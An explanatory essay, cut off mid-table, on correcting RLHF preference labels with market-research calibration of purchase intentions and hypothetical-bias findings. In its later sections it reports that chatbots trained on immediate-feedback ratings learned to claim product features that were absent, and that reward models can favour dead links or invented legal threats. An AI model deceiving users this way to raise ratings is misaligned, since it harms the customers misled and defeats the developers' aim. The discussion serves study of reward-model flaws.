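# Correcting human preference labels for reward models with purchase intention calibration methods

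## What preference labels record, and what purchase intention research corrects

Developers of AI assistants train them partly on preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better, and sometimes by how much. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these labels to score any response numerically, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is mostly useful for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tone. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from an online course on RLHF, describes preferences as what developers use when a question has no right answer.

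Market researchers have worked for decades with evidence similar to preference labels. They ask people whether they will buy a product, later find out who bought it, and use the result to correct the answers to the next survey, because more people say they will buy a product than actually buy it. Raters might likewise overstate how much better one response is, or reward things that the assistant's users don't value. If so, the market researchers' methods might help to correct preference labels.

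### One label, from the click to the trained assistant

Suppose a tenant wants a landlord to return a deposit and asks an assistant to draft the email. Response A is four courteous paragraphs, and Response B is three plain sentences that give the sum and a deadline. A rater reads both and clicks A.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this step at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked, and at each turn they chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. The crowdworkers could also grade how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest grade and ignored the grades on the rest, so a moderate preference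 counted the same as a strong one.

To get from clicks to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater picks A, a gap of 1.1 means 75%, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them. In practice that means minimising the sum, over all labels, of

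$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. If A and B start with equal scores, the click on A costs 0.69. Widening the gap to 1.1 cuts the cost to 0.29. This one label would go on pushing the gap wider forever, and what stops it is other raters clicking B on the same pair or on similar ones. If 75 raters in 100 choose A, the total cost is lowest at a gap of $\ln(75/25)$, about 1.1.

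The gap between two scores is only the raters' rate of agreement expressed on a different scale. A hundred raters who split 75 to 25 produce the same gap whether their preferences are strong or faint. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual reading of these numbers, which treats each label as a noisy sample of one stable preference, so that the noise averages out with enough labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions behind this reading: that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the raters recovers the true signal when they disagree. Averaging reduces random error but not an error that most raters share. If most of them like long polite emails more than tenants do, a million more labels will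 only measure that liking more precisely.

The last stage trains the assistant against the scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, states the aim in a sentence: maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is the assistant as it stood before this stage. In symbols, training looks for the assistant $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

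The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. *Lecture 10* cites a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 in open-instruct, an open-source training library. Without some restraint like this, the assistant can learn too much from the reward and get worse elsewhere, which Lambert calls over-optimization in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

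The exact solution to this objective is an assistant that produces each response with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1.1 in favour of A triples the odds of A against B. Either doubling the gap or halving $\beta$ would raise the odds ninefold instead. The size of a score gap therefore matters in training as well as its sign, and labels that exaggerate every gap have the same effect as setting the penalty too low.

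### One purchase intention, from the survey to the forecast

*Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) gives the standard survey question as "How likely are you to purchase product x in the next y months?" Answers range from 5 ("definitely will buy") to 1 ("definitely will not buy"). Morwitz cites a 1989 study in which 70 to 90 percent of market research firms' clients said they regularly measured and used purchase intentions.

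Suppose a manufacturer asks 1,000 people about a new kettle and checks six months later which of them bought it. With invented numbers, the record might look like this:

| Answer | People | Bought within six months | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Probably will buy | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| May or may not buy | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Probably will not buy | 250 | 10 | 4% |
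| Definitely will not buy | 150 | 3 | 2% |

The manufacturer now surveys 1,000 people about a toaster. Of these, 150 answer "definitely", 250 "probably", 300 "may or may not", 200 "probably not" and 100 "definitely not". Counting the top two answers as sales would give 400 buyers. Applying the kettle's purchase rate for each answer gives 60 + 50 + 30 + 8 + 2, or 150 buyers. This forecast assumes that each answer has the same purchase rate for toasters as for kettles.

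Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, call the first group a calibration sample, because the researcher has both intentions and purchases, and the second a prediction sample, because the researcher has only intentions. A calibration function converts an answer into an expected purchase, as the last column of the table does here. For cars, their calibration sample was 2,000 households that answered in late 1988 and reported their purchases a year later. About 10% had intended to buy, and about 5% did. The prediction sample was 1,000 households from late 1989. Commercial forecasters do the same on a larger scale. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 7* describes BASES II, a forecasting service from 1978. Its owner had thousands of past tests linking scale answers to real first purchases, and used them to discount the over-optimistic answers people tend to give when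 they see only a product description.

Sun and Morwitz give three reasons why purchases differ from stated intentions. People misreport their intentions in systematic ways, for instance by exaggerating their interest in something new and desirable. Their circumstances change after the survey. And even a sincere, unchanged intention doesn't always lead to a purchase, for example when the shop is out of stock.

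### The same terms for two AI responses

In the revealed preference approach, as *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) defines it, economists observe what people do or choose in real life. In the stated preference approach, they ask what people would do or choose in a hypothetical situation. The discrepancy between stated and revealed preferences is called hypothetical bias. The rater's click on A is a stated preference, because the rater has no deposit to recover and loses nothing if the email fails. If the tenant reads both drafts and sends B, that choice is a revealed preference, because the tenant bears the consequences.

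AI researchers don't always draw the line there. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in AI responses with the ratings the same people then gave to 29,347 responses. They called the ratings revealed preferences. By the economists' definition, the ratings were also stated preferences, because the raters had almost nothing at stake, although rating a specific response is more concrete than filling in a survey about responses in general.

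The criterion is whatever the labels are supposed to predict, which may be a later behaviour, an outcome, or a judgment the person makes after more thought. For the email, it could be which draft tenants send or whether they get the deposit back. B might recover the deposit more often even if most tenants send A. Choosing between such criteria is a separate problem, and for now the criterion is which draft tenants send.

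Suppose raters prefer drafts like A in 90% of such pairs and tenants send them in 60%. The raters have the direction right, but their labels overstate the preference, implying a score gap of 2.2 where the tenants' choices imply 0.4. Distortion is an error in how much each feature contributes to the score. Suppose A is both more courteous and longer than B. Raters reward both qualities, while tenants value courtesy exactly as much as raters do but don't care about length. The labels are then right for pairs that differ only in courtesy but wrong for pairs that differ in length, and any single discount that corrected the second group would introduce errors into the first.

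Distortion looks like a more serious problem for training than overstatement. If labels overstate every gap by the same factor, the developer can correct this by raising $\beta$ by that factor. Developers tune $\beta$ anyway, so some have presumably done this without knowing it. But no setting of $\beta$ corrects a distortion. An assistant that learns from the raters in the example will write longer emails than tenants want at any $\beta$ that lets it learn courtesy. Overstatement is still a problem when it differs between kinds of prompt, say twofold for emails and fivefold for medical questions, because a single $\beta$ can't correct both.

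### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Reward model engineers and market researchers both talk about calibration, and they mean different checks.

Bai and colleagues tested the accuracy of their reward model's probabilities on pairs from outside the training set. At each score gap, they compared how often the model agreed with the rater against the rate the logistic formula predicts. A model trained only on helpfulness labels matched the formula very well, and one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels was slightly under-confident. They concluded that, within the range of scores they had checked, a given gain in reward would translate into a predictable rate of preference among people like their crowdworkers.

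In market research, calibration means using what people say they will buy to estimate what they will actually buy. In *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings*, Infosino (1986) compared consumers' ratings from a mail survey a few weeks before a product's launch with what the same consumers bought afterwards.

A reward model can do perfectly on the engineers' check and badly on the market researchers'. In the email example, a model that gives A a 90% chance of winning is exactly right about raters but 30 percentage points off about tenants. Bai and colleagues reported a real case in which crowdworkers, whom they hadn't expected to do much fact-checking, often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. The better a reward model predicts those crowdworkers' choices, the higher it scores responses with dead links, even though any user who clicks on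 one will immediately see that it doesn't work.

The labels may not even predict other people's labels very well. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was poor, so agreement may be higher across the whole dataset.

### How far the analogy goes

Juster (1964), in *Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, found that households that say they intend to buy something do buy it at a higher rate than other households, so their statements are worth correcting rather than discarding. Preference labels are probably worth correcting for the same reason. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels reflect no real preference, in which case a calibration function has nothing to recover, but even they accept that raters plausibly have stable views when one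 response is clearly better than the other.

Two of Sun and Morwitz's three reasons also apply fairly directly to preference labels. Raters can misreport their preferences systematically, and they can sincerely prefer a response that nobody goes on to use. The third reason, changed circumstances, matters less, at least when the user acts on a response within minutes.

The biggest difficulty in applying purchase intention methods to preference labels is that no purchase follows a label. When a survey asks people whether they will buy a kettle, researchers can eventually check the answers against sales figures. For a rater's choice between two responses, they have to decide what the label should have predicted and then collect data on that outcome.

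The rater is also often not the user. Sun and Morwitz could match each household's intention with that same household's purchase. A paid rater who judges a deposit email has no later behaviour to match, so any comparison with tenants mixes the difference between saying and doing with the difference between raters and tenants. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists as an open question whether labels from the workplace transfer to end users at all. Some raters are closer to being users. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers had to continue the conversation with the response they picked, which gave them a small stake in the choice. ChatGPT has shown its own users two responses side by side, so the person choosing had asked the question.

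Purchase intention questions and preference labels also differ in form. A purchase intention question usually covers one product, and respondents can answer "definitely will not buy". A preference label compares two responses and marks one as better, even if the tenant would have deleted both. The five-point table therefore has no direct counterpart for ordinary labels. Studies in which consumers choose between products are a closer match, because they produce the same kind of data and economists analyse them with the same logistic formula.

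Errors in a reward model can also do more harm than errors in a sales forecast. A forecast that is too high for one kettle does limited damage, but training an assistant is a search for high-scoring responses, so it tends to find those that the reward model scores too highly. Bai and colleagues saw significant robustness failures as training pushed towards scores far above the range where they had checked calibration. A correction that holds on ordinary pairs of responses may therefore fail on the responses that training later produces.

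No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure on reward model data, from collecting a calibration sample with a behavioural criterion to training an assistant on the corrected labels. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) comes close to the consumer research part. Five hired labellers ranked responses and entered the amount they would pay to move from the worse one to the better, but they didn't actually pay. The paper defends this by citing experimental economics, where, it reports, stated and incentivised amounts often don't differ much. That may be true for the goods in those experiments, but without real payments the study can't show whether it is true for AI responses.

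## How far stated intentions and values depart from behaviour

Economists have run hundreds of comparisons between what people say they would pay and what they then pay, and most of these studies find that people overstate. Market researchers have been comparing what people say they will buy with what they buy for even longer, with more mixed results. In both fields, the gap varies too much from case to case for a single discount to fit.

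### Intentions and later purchases

The simplest check is to sort people by whether they said they would buy, then count the buyers in each group. Theil and Kosobud (1968) did this for cars in *How Informative Are Consumer Buying Intentions Surveys?* Fewer than half of the households that said they intended to buy a car bought one, and most of the households that did buy had not said they intended to.

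Most buyers hadn't planned to buy, in large part because few households plan to buy a car in any given period. Even a low purchase rate among all the others therefore produces a lot of buyers. Households often depart from their stated plans for ordinary reasons. In Morwitz's examples, two households answer the survey honestly, but one plans to buy a car and then someone loses a job, while the other has no such plan until its old car is destroyed in an accident.

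Social psychologists usually measure the link between intentions and behaviour as a correlation, which is 0 when intentions do not help predict behaviour and 1 when they predict it perfectly. Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988), in *The theory of reasoned action*, averaged this correlation over 87 behaviours and got about 0.53. Squaring that gives 0.28, so differences in intention accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in what people did.

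Intentions can correlate with behaviour without affecting it. Someone who has drunk the same coffee for years will say they intend to buy it and will buy it, but habit may explain both. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore reviews 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions or to a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour.

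These experiments parallel reward modelling more closely than the correlations do. Training an assistant changes its responses to raise raters' approval, and the developer wants to know how much of the rise will carry over to users. The experiments give a reason to expect that a large gain in approval will bring a smaller gain in whatever the labels are supposed to predict. But "about half" isn't a discount to apply to AI responses, because the experiments concerned other behaviours and measured intention and behaviour on different scales.

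### When intentions predict better

Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997), in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, studied what makes intentions more or less accurate. In the version they published in 2007, intentions correlated more strongly with purchases for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods such as cars than for things people buy every week, and over short time horizons than over long ones. Intentions also predicted purchases better when respondents compared several products than when they judged one alone.

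The result on time horizons has at least one apparent exception. *Stated purchase intent can anticipate consumer behavior* (Hollis, 2019), a short trade commentary, cites an analysis by Findlay, Michael and Hofmeyr that compared people's stated brand intentions with their recorded purchases of packaged goods. The analysis found little relationship over three months and a far stronger one over twelve. Hollis's explanation is that households rotate among several brands, and promotions and empty shelves affect what they buy on any single trip, but a year includes enough trips for their underlying preference to show.

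The two findings are compatible if the kind of purchase matters. A plan to buy one car has another chance to fall through with every extra month, whereas a preference for one brand of cereal is hard to judge from a single purchase. A tenant's choice of which draft to send is more like buying the car, because it happens once and soon. Returning to an assistant repeatedly is more like buying cereal, so a developer who wanted labels to predict it would need to observe the same users for a long time.

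### How opposite errors cancel in a total

In *Bias and variability in purchase intention scales*, Wright and MacRae (2007) combined published studies in two meta-analyses and found that the scales were unbiased, meaning that errors in the predicted share of buyers averaged about zero. This finding challenges the common view that people overstate what they will buy.

An unbiased total is compatible with the poor individual predictions in the car data. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 households whether they will buy a car, with these invented results:

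| | Bought | Did not buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would buy | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Said they would not | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A hundred households said they would buy and a hundred bought, so the forecast of total sales was exactly right. But the survey was wrong about 120 individual households, because 60 that planned to buy did not and 60 others bought without planning to. Predicting that no household would buy would have been wrong about only 100. The survey answers are still informative, since 40% of the households that intended to buy did so, compared with 7% of the others.

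More generally, let $q$ be the share of people who state an intention, $r$ the purchase rate among them, and $s$ the purchase rate among everyone else. The share who buy is

$$q\,r + (1-q)\,s$$

and this equals $q$, the share who said they would, only when

$$q\,(1-r) = (1-q)\,s$$

The left side counts the intenders who don't buy, and the right side counts the non-intenders who do. The two sides need not be equal. If 30% of people say they will buy a more popular product, and the purchase rates stay at the table's 40% and about 7%, about 17% will buy it. The survey then overstates demand by nearly a factor of two. If only 2% say they will buy, about 7% will, and the survey understates demand by more than a factor of three. The purchase rates for each answer are the same in all three cases, and only the number of people giving each answer changes.

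A meta-analysis that pools popular and unpopular products could find no bias on average even if nearly every forecast in it was wrong, because overestimates and underestimates would cancel. The errors didn't cancel in Sun and Morwitz's car survey, where about 10% of respondents intended to buy and about 5% did.

Total stated intentions can still help predict sales. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, found in four data sets that forecasts using intentions were more accurate than extrapolating the trend in past sales. Combining the forecasting methods with equal weights produced error rates about a third lower than those of extrapolation. An earlier study had found the opposite, so the result may depend on the products.

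No correction can remove all of the individual error, because some of it is chance. A household with a 40% probability of buying a car will either buy one or not, and its answer will look wrong in one of those cases however honest it was. According to Wright and MacRae, earlier analysts had shown that chance of this kind explains most of the errors in predictions from intentions. A calibration function should therefore give a probability, and the way to judge it is over groups of similar cases. (The Juster scale, a survey question from the 1960s, asks people for the probability directly.)

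Developers of AI assistants also rely on totals, commonly the win rate, which is the share of pairs in which raters prefer the new version's response to the old version's. Suppose raters prefer the new version's email in 550 of 1,000 pairs, and tenants, shown the same pairs, also send the new version's email in 550. The win rate matches the tenants' choices overall, but it would still match if raters and tenants disagreed on 400 of the pairs, 200 in each direction.

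A reward model trained on those 1,000 labels learns from every pair, including the 400 disagreements. If the disagreements are unrelated to anything in the emails, they mostly add noise. But if raters picked the longer email in nearly all 400, the model will learn to reward length, and a developer who compared only the overall win rate with tenants' choices would miss the problem. Matching win rates are therefore weak evidence that labels are free of distortion.

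### What people say they would pay

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. Studies of willingness to pay usually express hypothetical bias as the ratio of the average amount people say they would pay to the average amount they pay when the purchase is real. A ratio of 1.5 means people overstate by 50% on average.

Real willingness to pay is hard to measure, because a buyer who expects to pay whatever they name has a reason to name too little. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes several ways round this. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, the participant names an amount and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the named amount, the participant must buy the product at that price. Otherwise there is no sale. If a mug is worth £6 to someone, naming £8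 risks having to pay £7 for it, and naming £4 risks missing the chance to buy it for £5. Naming £6 avoids both risks, so the participant does best to name what the mug is worth to them. In the hypothetical version, the researcher asks about the same mug but sells nothing.

*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people's hypothetical stated values were about three times their actual values on average. Later meta-analyses have included more studies and mostly found lower figures. Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed more than 500 articles and kept 131 studies for *Understanding hypothetical bias*. A university press release about that work, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), gives the overall difference as almost twofold.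 In the release, Hu warned that even this could be too low, since the "real" payments also come from experiments, in which people may know they are being watched.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used stricter inclusion criteria. They kept only comparisons that used the same method to get the hypothetical and actual amounts, because switching from, say, an open question to an auction can itself change people's answers. This left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The mean ratio of hypothetical to actual amounts was 2.60, in line with the usual belief that people overstate two- or threefold, but the median was only 1.35.

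Other collections show the same split:

| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Summary less affected by extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 (median) |
| Atozou and colleagues, all | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 (median) |
| Atozou and colleagues, no attempt to reduce bias | 291 | 2.52 | 1.58 (median) |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 | 3.2 | 1.79 (pooled) |

*Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) draws on 87 studies, about half on private goods such as food and half on public goods such as conservation. The third row leaves out studies that used a technique to make hypothetical answers more realistic. Ordinary preference labelling uses no such technique, so 1.58 is probably the fairest of the paper's medians for comparison. The pooled figure from Kanya and colleagues (2019) comes from a statistical model that gives more weight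 to more precise studies.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

A few extreme studies account for most of the difference. A ratio can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit, and in Murphy and colleagues' data it ranged from 0.76 to 25.08. If nine studies find a ratio of 1.35 and a tenth finds 25, the mean is about 3.7, which isn't close to any of the ten results. Very high ratios are also more likely when the real payment is small, because overstating it by a few dollars then raises the ratio a lot.

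Averaging the ratios of stated to actual payments also biases the result towards overstatement. If people state twice what they pay in one study and half of what they pay in another, the two errors are proportionally equal and opposite. But the mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like a 25% overstatement. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this because the logarithms of 2 and 0.5 sum to zero.

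Schmidt and Bijmolt used logarithms partly for this reason. They dropped two comparisons in which people had overstated what they would pay eightfold and ninefold, then analysed the remaining 115, which came from 77 studies, all of consumer goods and services. They estimated the average overstatement at 21%. In 16 of the 115, people had understated what they would pay.

The 21% figure may be too low. The paper describes natural logarithms, but the values it gives for the two dropped comparisons, 0.91 and 0.96, are the base-10 logarithms of about eight and nine. If the other 115 values are also in base 10, the average overstatement would be about 54%, which is also closer to the medians in the table. The base affects the size of the paper's percentages but not the direction of its findings.

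*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* asked labellers what they would pay for better responses, without requiring them to pay. The paper is half right that stated and real amounts often don't differ much. In half of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons, the stated amount was at most 1.35 times the real one. But Atozou and colleagues found that one comparison in ten had a ratio above roughly 3.7 for private goods and 4 for public ones, and unpaid answers alone don't show whether the gap is small or large.

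If overstatement varies as much in preference labels as it does in stated payments, that variation is a bigger problem for a developer than the typical amount of overstatement. Tuning $\beta$ can correct for a uniform overstatement, but not for one that differs between kinds of prompt.

### Disagreement about the causes

It would help to know which circumstances produce the high ratios, but the meta-analyses agree much less on what causes hypothetical bias than on whether it exists. Murphy and colleagues say that no theory explains it and that their results change with the statistical model.

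Results conflict on whether students show more bias. Murphy and colleagues found more bias in studies that used students, but those studies were also laboratory experiments, so the setting may have been responsible. Schmidt and Bijmolt found less bias among students, and Penn and Hu found that students were no less reliable than anyone else. Results also conflict on designs that ask the same person for both a hypothetical and a real amount. Murphy and colleagues found that this reduced the bias, perhaps because people try to be consistent. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that it increased the bias, and suggested that people contrast the two questions.

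Evidence on whether the type of good affects the bias is also mixed. According to Atozou and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, List and Gallet found less bias for private goods than for public ones, while Foster and Burrows (2017) found more. In Atozou and colleagues' own data, the medians are nearly identical, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones.

Some of these findings rest on very few observations. List and Gallet reported more bias when people say what they would accept to give something up than when they say what they would pay to get it. Murphy and colleagues traced this to two observations from a single study, with ratios at least 17 times the mean of the other such observations. That study had also used different methods for the hypothetical and the real amounts. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, later found no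 significant difference between hypothetical and real answers about what people would accept for a container of honey.

Murphy and colleagues put most weight on a different pattern, that the bias grows with the amount people state. Their simplest model predicts a ratio of 1.84 for a stated value of about $7 and 2.59 for one of about $27. This pattern comes partly from how the ratio is calculated. The stated amount is the numerator, so a group that happens to state a high amount will tend to have a high ratio too. Schmidt and Bijmolt compared the bias with the real payment instead, which would push the result in the opposite direction, and still found slightly more bias for expensive products. The increase was only about 0.02% per dollar and was borderline statistically significant.

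The conditions in these studies give some guidance on where to expect stated preferences to depart from behaviour, but they are not enough to choose a correction for preference labels.

### Which conditions resemble preference labelling

Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found intentions more informative when people compared options, as a rater does when picking A over B. Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when people chose among options than when they named an amount, and suggested that seeing the alternatives makes people think harder about trade-offs. Penn and Hu likewise found less bias in choice experiments, in which people choose among products that differ in several features, including price.

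Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite, contrary to what most marketing academics had assumed. Amounts inferred from people's choices among products overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than amounts people named directly. The conflict may arise partly because Murphy and colleagues' choice category includes yes-or-no votes on a single price and covers public goods, while Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer products and services.

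The conflict may also come from how researchers convert choices into amounts of money. They calculate the price at which a product would be no more attractive than buying nothing. If people give too little attention to price when the money is imaginary, that price will be too high, even if they pick the same product they would pick in a shop. Their choices could then correctly identify the better product but give a wrong estimate of how much better it is. If the same is true of preference labels, a developer can rely on them more for which response is better than for any strength of preference inferred from them.

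An ordinary preference label doesn't involve a price, but using a response takes time and effort. A user who follows a ten-step plan spends an afternoon on it, and a user who relies on a quotation may need to check it first. The rater does little of this work, and so may give too little credit to responses that are quick to use or easy to verify, much as people neglect price when they state what they would buy. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies involved AI responses.

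The lack of consequences should make labels less reliable in general, as it does stated payments. However, the ratios between stated and real payments may overstate the problem for labels. Schmidt and Bijmolt point out that people can name amounts they couldn't afford, because a budget limits only real spending. Choosing between two free emails involves no budget, so labelling has no obvious equivalent of this exaggeration.

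Unfamiliarity is more worrying. Schmidt and Bijmolt sorted products by how much effort people put into searching for them, from convenience goods (least) to specialty goods (most). For a typical study where people named the amount they would pay, their model predicts an overstatement of 9% for convenience goods and 28% for specialty goods. They attribute the difference to how hard it is to judge what a specialty product will be worth in use. Novelty alone made no difference in their data, although Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found that intentions predict purchases less well for new products.

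Prompts similarly differ in how hard their responses are to judge. Most raters can tell whether an email to a landlord is polite, but far fewer can tell whether the deadline it sets has any basis in law, and a rater with no legal training has to guess how useful that part of the email will be. If hard-to-judge responses behave like specialty goods, labels on legal, medical and technical prompts need a larger correction than labels on everyday writing. A calibration sample of only everyday prompts would miss this difference.

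The short time horizon should help labels predict what the user does next. The advantage is smaller when predicting whether the deposit is returned, which may take weeks and also depends on the landlord.

None of these studies accounts for the difference between raters and users. In about 86% of Atozou and colleagues' comparisons, one group stated an amount and a different group paid. Researchers can learn about hypothetical bias this way if the groups are otherwise alike, for instance because people were randomly assigned to them. Raters and tenants are not alike in this way, so the gap between raters' labels and tenants' choices could be larger than any of the hypothetical bias ratios suggests.

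## Choosing what the labels should predict

No purchase follows a preference label, so a developer has to choose a criterion for the labels to predict before correcting them. Labels that favour the right response too strongly by one criterion may favour the wrong response by another.

Labels could predict whether the user accepts or edits the response, returns to the product, pays for it, or succeeds at the task. They could also predict a rating given once the consequences are known, or a considered judgment. Most of these are hard to use because a label compares two responses, but a tenant sends only one email, so nobody learns what the other would have achieved. The usual solution is to randomly give some tenants response A and others response B, then compare the groups.

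Which responses the developer compares also matters. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, studied votes on 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Vote counts depend on how many people saw an answer and when, so they ranked each answer only against others to the same question. Logs of what users do with AI responses likewise need to be compared within each prompt, because some prompts attract more use whatever the assistant writes.

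### What users do with a response

Acceptance shows whether a response looked good enough to use. Software can log whether the user copied, inserted or sent the response, and how much they edited it first. Acceptance is the closest equivalent to a purchase, and it takes very little effort to collect. But people accept responses they haven't checked, and they sometimes edit a good draft heavily because the message matters to them.

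Users also regret some of what they accept. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives and exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". An acceptance log would count all of those messages as successes.

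Return rates show whether people expect the product to be worth their time. Developers can measure them by randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant and counting how many in each group are still active weeks later. Return rates are weak evidence about any single response, and they can be higher after a bad one. A tenant whose email fails to recover a deposit may be back the next day, while one who gets the money has no reason to return. Sharma and colleagues also describe users who consulted Claude compulsively, some despite saying they intended to act on their own.

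Payment shows that the service as a whole is worth its price to whoever pays. Billing records give upgrades, renewals and cancellations. One subscription covers thousands of responses, though, and the payer may be an employer who never reads any of them, or someone who forgot to cancel. (Asking what a user would pay for one response over another is a way to measure intensity, and becomes a criterion only if they really pay.)

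### Whether the task succeeded

Task success means that the response did what the user needed, such as producing code that runs or getting a landlord to return a deposit. Automated tests can measure it for code, but for most other tasks the developer has to ask the user later. It is attractive when available because it is the only candidate that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the response.

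Checking outcomes can mislead when the check covers only part of the task. For example, code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. Some landlords return deposits whatever the tenant's email says and others never do, so a developer may need thousands of cases to detect a modest difference between drafts. A response can also succeed by harming someone else. An email that invents a legal threat might recover more deposits than an honest one, and a reward model calibrated to deposits alone would learn to give invented threats higher scores.

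### Ratings given after the consequences

A rating given later is still a statement, but the person making it knows more. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this affects training by simulating an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. In the shop, a customer has one absolute requirement, such as an 8K television, and chooses among three products. Only the chatbot can see the products' features, so the customer has to ask about them. The other two services work the same way.

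They defined the customer's true utility as

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the purchase lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a qualifying product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one test case, two televisions had 8K resolution, one at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

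The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to two shops' chatbots, chose what to buy from each, and then gave a preference between the two services. The preference came either right after the choices (immediate feedback) or after the model was told whether the purchases met the requirement (hindsight). Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each service and used them to train smaller models as chatbots.

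With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the shop, the chatbot based on Llama-2-7B ended with a satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead gave a satisfaction score of only 0.41 but a true utility of 0.18. Restaurants and courses showed the same pattern. The chatbots trained on immediate feedback had learned to claim features that the products lacked. In the television example, one recommended a $1,010 set as the cheapest with 8K, although the product data didn't list that set's resolution, and the simulated customer bought it.

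Immediate ratings reward a chatbot for lying because they depend on what the customer expects, and lies can raise those expectations. Once the customer has bought a product, an optimistic description can't change whether it has 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on the error from asking too soon. Suppose the consequences arrive in steps, each worth between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. A rater who has seen $N$ steps can misjudge the difference in value between two responses by at most

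$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of 1, the limit is 9 at $N = 0$, about 1.1 at $N = 20$ and 0.05 at $N = 50$. It shrinks as $N$ grows because the formula assumes that later consequences matter less. That assumption is reasonable for a television, but not for harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on an assistant.

In the human study, 200 people took part in ten of the shopping scenarios. Each person interacted with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained in one of the two ways, rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and their choices determined the regret rate.

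| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
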